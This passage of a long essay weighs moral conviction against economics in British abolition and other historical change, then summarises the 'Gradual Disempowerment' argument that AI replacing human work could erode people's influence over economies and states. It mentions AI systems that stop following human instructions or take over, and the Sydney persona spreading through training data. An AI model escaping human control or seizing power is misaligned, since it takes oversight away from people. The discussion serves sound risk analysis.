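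In 2019, Stuart Gietel-Basten and colleagues tried to make the comparison more exact by combining data from other countries into an artificial China, weighted so that its birth rate and development resembled the real country's before the campaigns. The real birth rate fell well below the artificial one after "Later, Longer, Fewer" began. The one-child policy seems to have made much less difference. The method depends on a close match, and no combination of countries is very much like Mao's China. But if the result is roughly right, most of the 400 million births either were prevented by the earlier campaign or would not have happened anyway.

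The one-child policy did change a great deal for the people who lived under it. Officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. Many parents wanted a son, and by the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. South Korea had a similar imbalance around 1990 without limiting births, so the policy was not the only cause. Neither government wanted a shortage of women.

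The Chinese government has since tried to raise the birth rate. It allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and many local governments now pay parents. Births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 9 million in 2023.

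## Do moral ideas change societies, or follow economic change?

In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to end the British slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it voted to free the slaves in most of the empire. This is probably the best-known case of a moral movement changing a society. But Marx thought people's ideas grow out of how they produce what they live on, and in 1944 the historian Eric Williams explained British abolition in a similar way.

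### Did abolition follow economic decline?

Eric Williams, who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* that Britain turned against its slave colonies once they had become a burden. Before 1776, sugar planters in the British West Indies bought cheap food and timber from the North American colonies and sold their sugar in Britain, where tariffs protected them from foreign competition. American independence disrupted these supplies, and French planters in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, grew sugar for less. British manufacturers were finding customers all over the world, so they needed the islands less and resented paying extra for West Indian sugar.

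Williams therefore grouped the end of the slave trade in 1807 and the end of slavery in 1833 with Parliament's decision in 1846 to stop favouring colonial sugar. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Doctorate a Best-Seller Eight Decades After Publication* quotes him as calling the three events "inseparable". He saw all three as attacks on the planters' monopoly in which capitalists joined the humanitarians.

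Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament acted. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, cite figures from Drescher and other historians showing that British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising, partly because the slaves of Saint-Domingue had revolted in 1791 and ruined Britain's main competitor. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07.

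The decline came after abolition, so it is unlikely to have been the cause. Drescher dates it to 1808–1814. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while it more than tripled in competing slave economies. By 1850 the British colonies produced only 15% of the world's sugar.

Williams still has defenders. In 2009 the historian David Ryden pointed out that planters had produced too much sugar in the years just before 1807, which lowered prices and left many of them in debt. The New York Review of Books accepts that *Econocide* undercut a vital part of Williams's argument, but says Drescher should have distinguished profits from the deeper weaknesses of the colonies. A profitable plantation could still depend on one crop, a tariff and a steady supply of kidnapped workers. These points may help explain why the planters resisted so weakly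 in 1807, but not why hundreds of thousands of people with no stake in sugar had signed petitions against the trade.

The sugar vote of 1846 also fits badly with the other two events. When the government proposed to cut the duties in 1841, abolitionists objected that Britain would then import slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, and they helped to bring the government down. According to Kaufmann and Pape, protecting free-grown sugar cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. The total was almost three times what Parliament paid to compensate the slave owners. Manufacturers wanted cheap sugar, while abolitionists defended duties that kept it expensive, so it is hard to see them as one movement. The manufacturers got their cheap sugar in 1846, and Brazil's imports of slaves rose steeply in the next few years.

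### What the campaign cost

From 1807 to 1867 Britain also tried to stop other countries from trading in slaves. It bribed and threatened their governments and sent warships to catch their slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's action against the trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. They identify eight kinds of loss and express each as a yearly average.

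| Source of loss | % of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |

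The stated total is 1.78%, but the lines add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the line for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the goods sold to slave traders.

Ships, officials and compensation account for only 0.14%. Most of the rest is business that Britain presumably lost by giving up the slave trade, and lost sales can overstate lost income. A Liverpool shipowner who stopped carrying slaves could carry cotton, and if he earned nine-tenths as much, the country lost only the other tenth. If three-quarters of the ships, money and workers found equally good employment elsewhere, the total falls from 1.78% to about 0.8%. Even that is more than three times the 0.23% of national income that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. The campaign also killed about 5,000 British people, mostly through disease.

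Many supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. A group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to sell fewer goods in Africa. The £20 million that Parliament voted to pay slave owners in 1833 was about 5% of the country's yearly output, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and officials expected to raise taxes by 4% for ten years to cover it.

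French and American observers suspected that Britain was using its campaign against the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas. The suspicion has some basis in the early years. In 1806, during the war with Napoleon, Parliament stopped British traders from supplying slaves to recently captured colonies, and abolitionists could present this as a way to avoid building up islands that might return to the enemy. The suspicion is much less convincing for the decades after the war. Kaufmann and Pape observe that the naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important sea routes, and that searching French ships damaged an alliance Britain wanted to keep.

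The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that moral conviction was the main reason members of Parliament voted to keep Britain's naval patrols against the slave trade, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of their recent paper. At their peak around 1850, the patrols took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. They did only modest good, freeing about 150,000 people in all, while slavers shipped about 2.1 million across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. The trade collapsed only after Brazil, by far the largest remaining buyer, banned it in 1850 under pressure from British warships, which had been seizing Brazilian slavers since 1845.

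### Why conviction wasn't enough

Most Britons had thought slavery wrong for decades before 1787 and had done nothing about it. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the people who acted were worried about Britain at least as much as about Africans. At the movement's core were Protestants outside the Church of England, who had to pay for a church they didn't belong to and couldn't hold many public offices. They saw the planters, the bishops and the aristocracy as parts of one corrupt system. Many also believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and the loss of America in 1783 seemed to them to be the start of that punishment.

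These Protestants never came close to a majority, but they won because politicians who cared less about slavery needed their support. Conservatives who feared revolution could more easily give up the slave trade than give the middle class the vote, since most of the damage from ending the trade would fall overseas. Parliament then passed the Reform Act of 1832 for reasons other than ending slavery, but the Act gave many of the Protestant campaigners the vote, and they made up about 21% of the electorate. The new Parliament passed emancipation the next year.

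Scholars disagree about how strong the planters' lobby was. Kaufmann and Pape count only twelve to nineteen committed supporters in the House of Commons by 1833, but *Capitalism and Slavery revisited* quotes the historian Michael Taylor as saying that the West India Interest "was the establishment". Both views may be right, because a duke who would never have called himself a spokesman for slavery might still have voted against taking away another man's property. That would explain why Parliament wouldn't free the slaves without paying their owners.

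### How easily the movement might not have formed

Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, thinks the least likely step was the formation of an antislavery movement. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argued that people who hold a moral view usually don't act on it. In an interview for Asterisk, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he compared eighteenth-century attitudes to slavery with present-day attitudes to meat. Many people suspect that eating meat is cruel but do it anyway because everyone does.

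In Brown's account, the American Revolution was decisive. British writers mocked slave owners who demanded liberty, and Americans blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves. Neither side did much about slavery at first, but the quarrel led people to see it as something for which somebody was to blame. After the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue, and most people in Britain could sign a petition without giving anything up. Brown also thinks individuals mattered. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that no one else had Thomas Clarkson's vision of a national campaign or his commitment to it. Clarkson started in his twenties, and Brown thinks he also wanted to make his name.

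The Quakers are Brown's best evidence that ideas needed the right surroundings. They had no priests who could silence dissenters, and they distrusted violence and wealth. In Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small part of the workforce, Quakers gradually agreed to expel any member who owned slaves. In Barbados, where the economy depended on sugar and slavery, Quakers held the same beliefs but never became important abolitionists. So a moral idea could grow where people saw slavery often enough to object to it but did not depend on it for their living.

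The philosopher William MacAskill drew on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that our values could easily have turned out differently, and that slavery might still be legal and common today if a few events had gone another way. He cares about this partly because he thinks a bad set of values might one day last for a very long time.

Brown's statements are more cautious than that, and they vary. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely". But in the interview with Asterisk he said he wasn't claiming that abolition was unlikely or highly contingent, only that it wasn't a natural part of modernisation. He thought slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. This is a claim about delay, and MacAskill needs the stronger claim that slavery might have survived until now.

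As a rough calculation, suppose a serious antislavery movement had a 1% chance of forming in any year. There would then be an 87% chance of one forming within two centuries, so losing Clarkson would have meant a delay. But as far as historians know, no such movement formed in the two thousand years before Clarkson, and at 1% a year the chance of that is about one in 500 million. So either such movements are far rarer than 1% a year, which supports MacAskill's argument, or something had recently made them more likely. Newspapers, parliaments, widespread literacy and a large middle class could each have done this, and none of them depended on Clarkson.

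### Industry, revolt and rival states

Many of MacAskill's readers suspected that the Industrial Revolution explained the rise of abolitionism, since both began in the same country at about the same time. When 80,000 Hours put this to Brown, he said that historians hadn't settled the matter. He flatly rejected the idea that people turn against slavery as they get richer, because the richest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to it. He thought that if economic growth did help, it did so by producing middle-class voters who resented slave owners' privileges.

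Industry at first made slavery more profitable. British mills needed cotton, and the enslaved population of the United States grew from about 900,000 in 1800 to nearly four million in 1860. Advanced technology doesn't rule out forced labour either, though Cohen thought it eventually would. In 1944 Germany was using more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them by force, and concentration camp prisoners built the V-2 rocket, the most sophisticated weapon of its kind. This shows that factories alone wouldn't have ended slavery quickly. It is poor evidence that an industrial economy could run on slaves for generations, because the German system lasted only a few years, in wartime and under constant terror.

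Other historians, beginning with C. L. R. James in *The Black Jacobins* (1938), give more credit to the slaves. The rebels of Saint-Domingue won their freedom in 1793, decades before any campaign in London could have freed them, and defeated Napoleon's army when he tried to enslave them again. Their revolt at first set back the British abolition movement by frightening conservatives away from any reform. A later revolt probably helped the movement. At Christmas 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans stopped work and fought the planters' militia. The planters blamed missionaries and burned their chapels, and some of the missionaries went home and told British churchgoers about it. Parliament now had reason to fear that keeping slavery would bring more rebellions. But enslaved people had been rebelling since antiquity, usually without ending slavery. The main exception was the Saint-Domingue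 revolt, which led the French parliament to abolish slavery in all of France's colonies in 1794, though Napoleon restored it in 1802. The Jamaican revolt influenced Parliament partly because Britain already had an abolition movement that could make use of it.

Rivalry between states ended some forms of bondage without any mass movement. Russia had about 23 million privately owned serfs when it lost the Crimean War in 1856. Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. His ministers also wanted a modern army with trained reserves, which was hard to create from serfs. Alexander freed the serfs in 1861. Educated Russians had read western critics of slavery, so Russia wasn't fully independent of the British example, but it had no petition campaign like Clarkson's.

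Brown told Asterisk that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. This goes too far, since Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, seven years before the London committee met, and Haiti had no help from Britain. He is right about the slave trade, though. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80% of it. Those efforts depended on Britain's navy, the largest in the world, which Britain owed to trade and industry. Brazil could have ignored the same movement in a country with less naval power, such as Denmark.

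### Morris on energy and values

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris argues that moral ideas follow economic change. In his view, how people get their energy limits how they can organise themselves, which in turn determines which values succeed. He estimates that people at the end of the last Ice Age each used about 4,000 kilocalories a day, including food and fuel. Romans at the height of the empire used around 31,000, and Americans in 2000 used 230,000.

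| | Equality | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | Strongly favoured | Fairly acceptable for settling disputes |
| Farmers | Hierarchy favoured, including rule by men | Less acceptable, except from rulers |
| Users of fossil fuels | Favoured in politics and between the sexes, less so in wealth | Hardly acceptable |

Foragers walk away from anyone who tries to give them orders, and they have little property to inherit. Farmers can't leave their fields, and large farming societies needed somebody to organise defence and irrigation. Morris thinks they also needed forced labour, because few people would leave their own plots to work for wages. Coal and oil then made wage labour so productive that employers no longer needed force. He argues that societies whose values suited their source of energy did better than their neighbours, so those values spread.

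For foragers and early farmers, he relies on anthropologists' reports and ancient writings. For modern societies, he uses the World Values Survey, in which people in richer countries tend to put less weight on religion and traditional authority. He also tells of an old Greek farmer he met on a dig in 1982. The farmer was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside it with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, the farmer said she didn't have a donkey.

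The book prints replies by four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that farming societies had a wider range of values than Morris allows, and that the ideas of an age may serve its rulers more than anyone else. The historian Jonathan Spence thought such broad categories miss what it was like to live in these societies. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would become of modern values if the energy ran out. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from those they ought to hold. A farmer who obeys his lord thinks obedience is right. If he came to believe he thought so only because it helped the harvest, he would have much less reason to obey. Morris's explanation may therefore work only for people who don't know about it.

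Classical Athens is a good test of Morris's claim that farming societies favor hierarchy. Its male citizens lived mainly from farming, yet they governed themselves as equals for most of two centuries. Morris treats trading cities like Athens as exceptions because they had more energy and wealth than ordinary farming societies. But Athens also kept tens of thousands of slaves and gave women no vote, so it departed from his pattern less than its reputation suggests.

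His account of forced labour is weaker. Serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1500, when almost everyone still farmed, and free peasants and tenants held much of China's farmland for centuries. Farming societies could evidently do without slaves and serfs, though many used them. The scheme also predicts the timing of abolition badly. Most slaves in the British Empire cut sugar cane by hand, and fossil fuels had hardly changed their work when Parliament freed them.

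### Garfinkel's comparison and the vegetarians

Ben Garfinkel, who worked with Dafoe on competition between states, made a more limited claim in an online discussion. The average society changed greatly between 10,000 BC and AD 1000, and he thinks it would have changed less than half as much, at least in intuitive terms, without technological and economic change. In his view, the available technology affects which kinds of society appear and which survive, and over thousands of years this explains much of how the average society changed.

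Garfinkel's claim is hard to test, because nobody has a scale for measuring how different two societies are. But it is more plausible than Morris's scheme in that it can be right about the average even if Athens, the Quakers and the Moriori did very unusual things, since accidents partly cancel out across many societies.

A commenter in the discussion offered the counterexample that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, even though southern China has a climate and crops much like those of parts of India. Surveys now put the share of vegetarians at a fifth to two-fifths in India and a few per cent in China. The commenter argued that this difference matters a great deal because factory farming may be one of the largest sources of suffering that people cause.

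In the early 1960s, people in China and India ate only about four or five kilograms of meat a year on average. Today the average is above sixty kilograms in China and still close to five in India. China is richer, which accounts for part of the gap, but Indian incomes have also multiplied and meat consumption there has barely changed. While nearly everyone in both countries was too poor to eat much meat, their beliefs about it made little difference to how many animals died. Once economic growth gave people a choice, those beliefs, which were more than two thousand years old, began to make an enormous difference.

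Garfinkel accepted the example and agreed that nearly random differences between cultures can be very important and lasting. He added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He also noted that if selection becomes much weaker in future, random drift might matter more by comparison. Drift means the accidental changes in custom that build up when no version has an advantage over the others.

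In the earlier illustration of Dafoe's argument, an advantage of 1% a year took 100 years to match the effect of accidents. An advantage of 0.1% would take 10,000 years, which is longer than cities have existed. During that time, a custom that competition would once have settled within a few generations would depend on chance or on what people believe.

### What was workable, and who got to choose

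In 1807, Britain could have sustained either slavery or free labour for generations without going hungry or falling behind its rivals. The United States and Brazil kept slavery and grew, while Britain gave it up and remained the strongest power in the world. Economic conditions therefore allowed either choice, and British campaigners, with a good deal of political luck, brought about abolition.

British abolitionists could succeed because the people who decided could bear the loss. West Indian sugar was worth about 4% of Britain's national income, and the voters lived an ocean away from the plantations. In the American states that seceded in 1860 and 1861, nearly four in ten people were slaves, and slave owners controlled the governments. Abolitionists there had the same arguments and often the same pamphlets, but it took a war to free the slaves. How much the people in power stand to lose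 from an idea seems to predict its success better than how good the arguments for it are.

Economics also strongly influenced what replaced slavery. Abolitionists had promised that free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than slaves. They were wrong, and many freed people left the plantations as soon as they could. The planters still needed workers to compete with Cuba, so from 1838 they brought in more than 400,000 people from India. Their contracts usually bound them for five years and allowed employers to have them jailed for missing work. Some abolitionists called this a new system of slavery and had it suspended for a few years, but it resumed and lasted until 1917. The government of India then stopped sending workers because Indian nationalists had made the system a national grievance and because Britain needed men and ships for the war.

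## Would economies and states still serve people if AI did the work?

The planters who brought Indian workers to the West Indies after 1838 paid, housed and fed them because they had no other way to get the cane cut, not out of any particular wish to support them. Most people today make their living in much the same way, though on friendlier terms, because employers want their work and shopkeepers want the money they earn.

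Even if people never steered history, and so have no control to lose, AI could remove the need for their work, which is one reason economies and states have served them. Alain described fishing boats that became seaworthy without anyone understanding why. This process suited the fishermen because every boat had to carry a crew. If boats could sail themselves and build copies of themselves, they would still have to float to survive, but they would no longer need room for a fisherman.

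*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures tend to serve people because they can't run without human work and participation. This tendency is known as implicit alignment. If AI replaces people in all three, people could slowly lose their influence without any sudden takeover, a process called gradual disempowerment.

### The argument in six steps

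Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument as six claims:

1. Large systems such as markets and governments do a fair job of giving people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
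4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. For example, a rich company can use its money to change the law and then grow richer under the new law.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to influence outcomes or even to feed themselves.

This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival that doesn't, and its managers must either copy the rival or close the firm. The argument requires that people keep choosing AI over human workers when AI is cheaper or better, but it doesn't require full automation to be inevitable, as Barnett and colleagues believe it is.

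The third claim is the most plausible, because people who have nothing to withhold usually have less say. The sixth needs much more support, because people can lose most of their influence over an economy and still be well fed.

### Where the money goes when wages shrink

About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, although some measures of this share have fallen by several percentage points since 2000. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. So people mostly produce things for other people, and firms that ignore what people want tend to go out of business.

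Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. Workers spend 90% of their income, and owners, who are richer, spend 40% of theirs. Together they spend 54 + 16 = 70 on consumer goods, the same share of income as in the United States, and the other 30 goes into investment, such as new factories. Then AI takes over most jobs, and wages fall to 10% of total income.

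| | Today | AI does most work, economy triples | AI does most work, economy grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Workers' spending | 54 | 27 | 90 |
| Owners' spending | 16 | 108 | 360 |
| Investment | 30 | 165 | 550 |
| Workers' share of all purchases | 54% | 9% | 9% |

Suppose workers' share of income falls to a sixth of what it was. If the economy triples, they can buy only half as much as before. If it grows tenfold, they can buy two-thirds more, but firms have much less reason to think about what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable but lose economic influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs.

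Relative disempowerment can become absolute if something people need is scarce. If the price of land also rises tenfold in the larger economy, workers who spend the same share of their money on land can buy only a sixth as much as before. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, described such a future in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025. He expects most goods and services to become cheaper and better at first, perhaps for a long time. The danger would come once the machine economy had doubled enough times to compete with people for land or energy, which would bring back something like a Malthusian economy.

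It is less obvious why so much of the income would go into investment, since people usually build factories because they expect to sell to consumers later. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes almost everything to running AI for purposes irrelevant to people, but presumably somebody would own the computers, and few owners would want them used that way.

Selection could produce an economy without consumers even if no owner wants one, because wealth gradually passes to whoever consumes least. Take two owners with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One spends half of the return and the other spends a tenth, so their fortunes grow by 5% and 9% a year. After 50 years the thriftier owner has 87% of their combined wealth, and after 100 years 98%. In practice, heirs often squander fortunes and governments tax them, so the process is slower than in this example and people can stop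 it.

Households can prosper even when they consume a low share of their country's output. Chinese households consume only about 40%, less than the 45% in the two AI columns. They have still become far richer over the past forty years, but Chinese factories needed Chinese workers throughout that time.

### What governments get from people

Governments depend on people for money, force and cooperation. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government loses money when Americans are too ill or too poorly educated to work. If AI companies earned most of the income and paid most of the tax, the government would have less financial reason to pay for schools and hospitals.

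Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. With autonomous weapons that reliably followed orders, the hardliners would not have faced this refusal, and AI surveillance might have found their opponents sooner. Kulveit and colleagues add that most tax collection and law enforcement relies on people complying willingly, and that officials use their own judgment when applying rules. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for people to follow or challenge without AI.

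Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing the owners of capital and paying everyone an income. In the example, a 56% tax on capital income would bring the workers' share of all income back to 60%. But Kulveit and colleagues think this would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

### Ideas that no longer need people

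An idea spreads only if somebody believes it, repeats it or acts on it. This limits how much it can harm the people who hold it, because groups with very destructive ideas tend to shrink, as the celibate Shakers did, or lose out to other groups. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas among themselves, an idea could keep spreading even as its human followers died out.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. They posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining. But the persona lasted partly because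 language models could easily reproduce it.

Ideas now depend on people to survive, which gives people weak protection. This dependence rules out ideas that quickly destroy their followers, but it still allows a great deal of suffering. Foot-binding, for example, crippled Chinese women for about a thousand years, and families kept it up because it helped their daughters marry.

### Did governments educate and enfranchise people because they needed them?

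Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because those states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. On this view, democracy spread through competition rather than moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies.

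There is good evidence that military rivalry encouraged governments to build schools. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, many French politicians blamed Prussia's better schools. France made primary education free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882. Philippe Aghion and colleagues reported in 2019 that governments in Europe, and later in a much larger group of countries, invested more in education when they faced military threats.

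Kulveit and colleagues also cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, but her work gives a less flattering reason for mass schooling. She found that governments often expanded primary education after civil wars to teach obedience. Chile did so after its civil war of 1859, especially in the provinces that had rebelled. This still supports the claim that governments depend on people's compliance, but it also means a government may respond to that dependence by making people easier to rule. Paglayan also showed that in most countries, most children were in primary school before democracy arrived, so voters can't have been the main cause.

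The vote followed military service in several countries. Swedish reformers campaigned for "one man, one rifle, one vote", and nearly all Swedish men gained the vote in 1909, eight years after the country expanded conscription. In 1914 about four in ten British men couldn't vote. Parliament gave the vote to almost all of them in 1918, along with most women over thirty. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without having fought a major war. Switzerland conscripted its men and relied on women's work as much as its neighbours did, yet it kept women from voting in national elections until 1971. Prussia had conscription for a century and still gave rich men's votes far more weight than poor men's.

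Slavery is a more serious counterexample, because it shows that life can get very bad for people whose work is essential. Caribbean planters needed slaves so badly that they shipped them across an ocean, yet they worked many of them to death. Polish lords also depended on their peasants, and bound them more tightly to the land in the second serfdom. Stalin's government needed farmers to feed its new industrial cities, yet it took so much of their grain that millions starved in 1932 and 1933.

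Being needed helps people mainly when they can withhold what others want from them. An English labourer after the Black Death could walk to another village for higher wages, while a slave who tried to leave risked a whipping or worse. Being needed has therefore protected people less reliably than Duvenaud suggests, but this doesn't make AI less worrying. People have sometimes suffered terribly even under rulers who depended on them, so they should not count on kindness from rulers who don't.

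Pensioners show that people can do well with the support of law and affection after employers no longer want them. Governments in rich countries spend around 8% of national output on public pensions, although few recipients work or serve in the military. Pensioners can vote and paid contributions in the past, and younger voters expect to grow old. But this arrangement has never been tested without a large working population.

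### Garfinkel's bet against democracy

Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that automation could undo the conditions that made democracy common. He draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that elites accept democracy when they fear a revolt more than what voters will do.

Industrialization gave elites less to lose from letting people vote and made it more dangerous to refuse. In a farming society, a landowner could lose everything if voters divided up his estate, because his tenants could farm it just as well without him. But breaking up a car factory would mostly destroy it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from public schools, which gave them better workers. Meanwhile, industrial workers lived close together in cities and could strike, and governments armed many of them for mass warfare.

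If machines did all the work and could put down protests, elites would have little to fear from refusing popular demands. They would also have more to lose from democracy, because people without jobs would have good reason to vote for heavy taxes on capital. Garfinkel suggests that conditions may favour democracy only in the period between industrialisation and full automation.

His other argument is that states were mostly dictatorships for about five thousand years and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Trends of that length often reverse, as Greek democracy and European witch-hunting did, though some trends, including Christianity, Islam and the state, have lasted far longer. The long record of dictatorship is also weak evidence about the future if industry made democracy possible, since almost all of those five thousand years were pre-industrial. His case therefore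 depends mainly on the economic theory, which he says can't explain many historical events by itself.

Elites who relied on automation may also be less secure than the theory implies. They would still have to trust one another and whoever controlled the machines. A group of equally powerful owners might keep courts and elections to settle their own disputes, as English barons once used Magna Carta against their king. But they could do that without letting anyone else vote.

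### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, or income from owning something valuable such as an oilfield. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as the closest existing parallel to a state funded by AI profits.

| Country | What happened to citizens |
|---|---|
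| Norway | A democracy before it found oil in 1969, it stayed one and saved much of the money in a public fund |
| Qatar | Citizens get generous benefits but have little say in government |
| Equatorial Guinea | The country became one of the richest in Africa on paper, but most people stayed poor |

Norway is encouraging because it already had strong courts, parties and unions when the oil money arrived. This suggests that countries might do best to set up rules for sharing AI income while governments still depend on voters' work. But the Norwegian state still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as nurses, teachers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed people's taxes or work.

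Qatar only partly fits the argument. Its rulers don't need their citizens' taxes and have given them few political rights, as the argument predicts. But about nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. If states looked after whoever they needed most, these workers would get the state benefits. Qatari citizens get them instead because they belong to the families and tribes whose loyalty the rulers want.

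The statistical evidence that oil wealth weakens democracy is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil were less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they didn't generally become more authoritarian as their oil income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only around 1980, after governments had taken over the profits from foreign companies. The later date makes sense if oil harms democracy through the income governments receive from it, but it also leaves less evidence to test the claim.

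Even oil states depend on some of their people. In late 1978, striking Iranian oil workers stopped nearly all exports, and the shah fled the country in January 1979. If AI had run the oilfields, the strike would not have cut off his income. So comparing AI to oil may understate the danger that states will stop serving their people, although a country with institutions like Norway's might still avoid it.

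### Could owners and voters keep control?

Wilbin put to Duvenaud the objection that if people own all the AI systems, they will get the profits and be richer and in some ways more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings similarly went from absolute power to a ceremonial role.

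These examples support relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Duvenaud thought the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, but many grew rich from coal, railways and city rents. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very wealthiest people until about 1880. The British king has little power today, but he is still rich. But the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people who ate the same food and wanted property law for their own protection. It is unclear whether an economy of machines would have a similar reason to respect human owners. Duvenaud called this one of the fuzzier parts of his story and said people might well keep a small income forever.

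Ownership would also protect people very unequally. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own. For everyone else, protection would have to come from voters and the law.

Duvenaud expects voters to become weaker too. He told Wilbin that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of free time, they could protest so effectively that governments would restrict their freedom to avoid collapse. People who lived on a fixed pool of public money would also compete over it, so each group would have a reason to silence the others. Wilbin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose their power because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud confirmed that he meant this, and conceded that people might instead work together to enlarge the pool.

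The claim about free time seems too strong. About 40% of Americans aged 16 and over already have no job, and they haven't made the country ungovernable. But most of them are retired, studying or caring for relatives, and people who had lost their careers to machines might be angrier. Duvenaud argues more convincingly that governments now have to let people move and meet freely so that they can go to work, and that full automation would remove that reason.

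He estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100. This is a personal judgment that covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future is one where people lose some influence gradually and then lose control faster, because AI systems stop following human instructions or take over.

### What if AI does as people ask?

AI systems that reliably followed instructions could strengthen people's influence. A voter could ask one to read a thousand-page bill and explain how it would affect her, and a small union could afford legal advice as good as its employer's. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and tools that help groups forecast and bargain.

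They reply that obedient AI doesn't remove the competition between those who use it. If the two states in the earlier arms race each had a faithful AI adviser, both advisers would still recommend arming. To do better, the states would need a way to make promises that each could check. AI might help with this, but reliable obedience alone isn't enough.

An obedient AI system also protects only the people it obeys. An army of perfectly obedient machines is safer for a president than for his opponents. How much it helps everyone else depends on who may give orders and whether anyone can overrule them, questions people were arguing about long before AI.

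### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. Their account, he argues, contains only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to the next. They say little about the strikes, new laws and political movements that might counteract this. They also assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, the United States and China have very different institutions.

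Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could change society before powerful AI exists. If enough people believe that machines will soon replace them, they may elect governments that slow the technology down, and so prevent what they feared. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI. He also expects some people to defend the technology against its opponents because they have become attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for a living.

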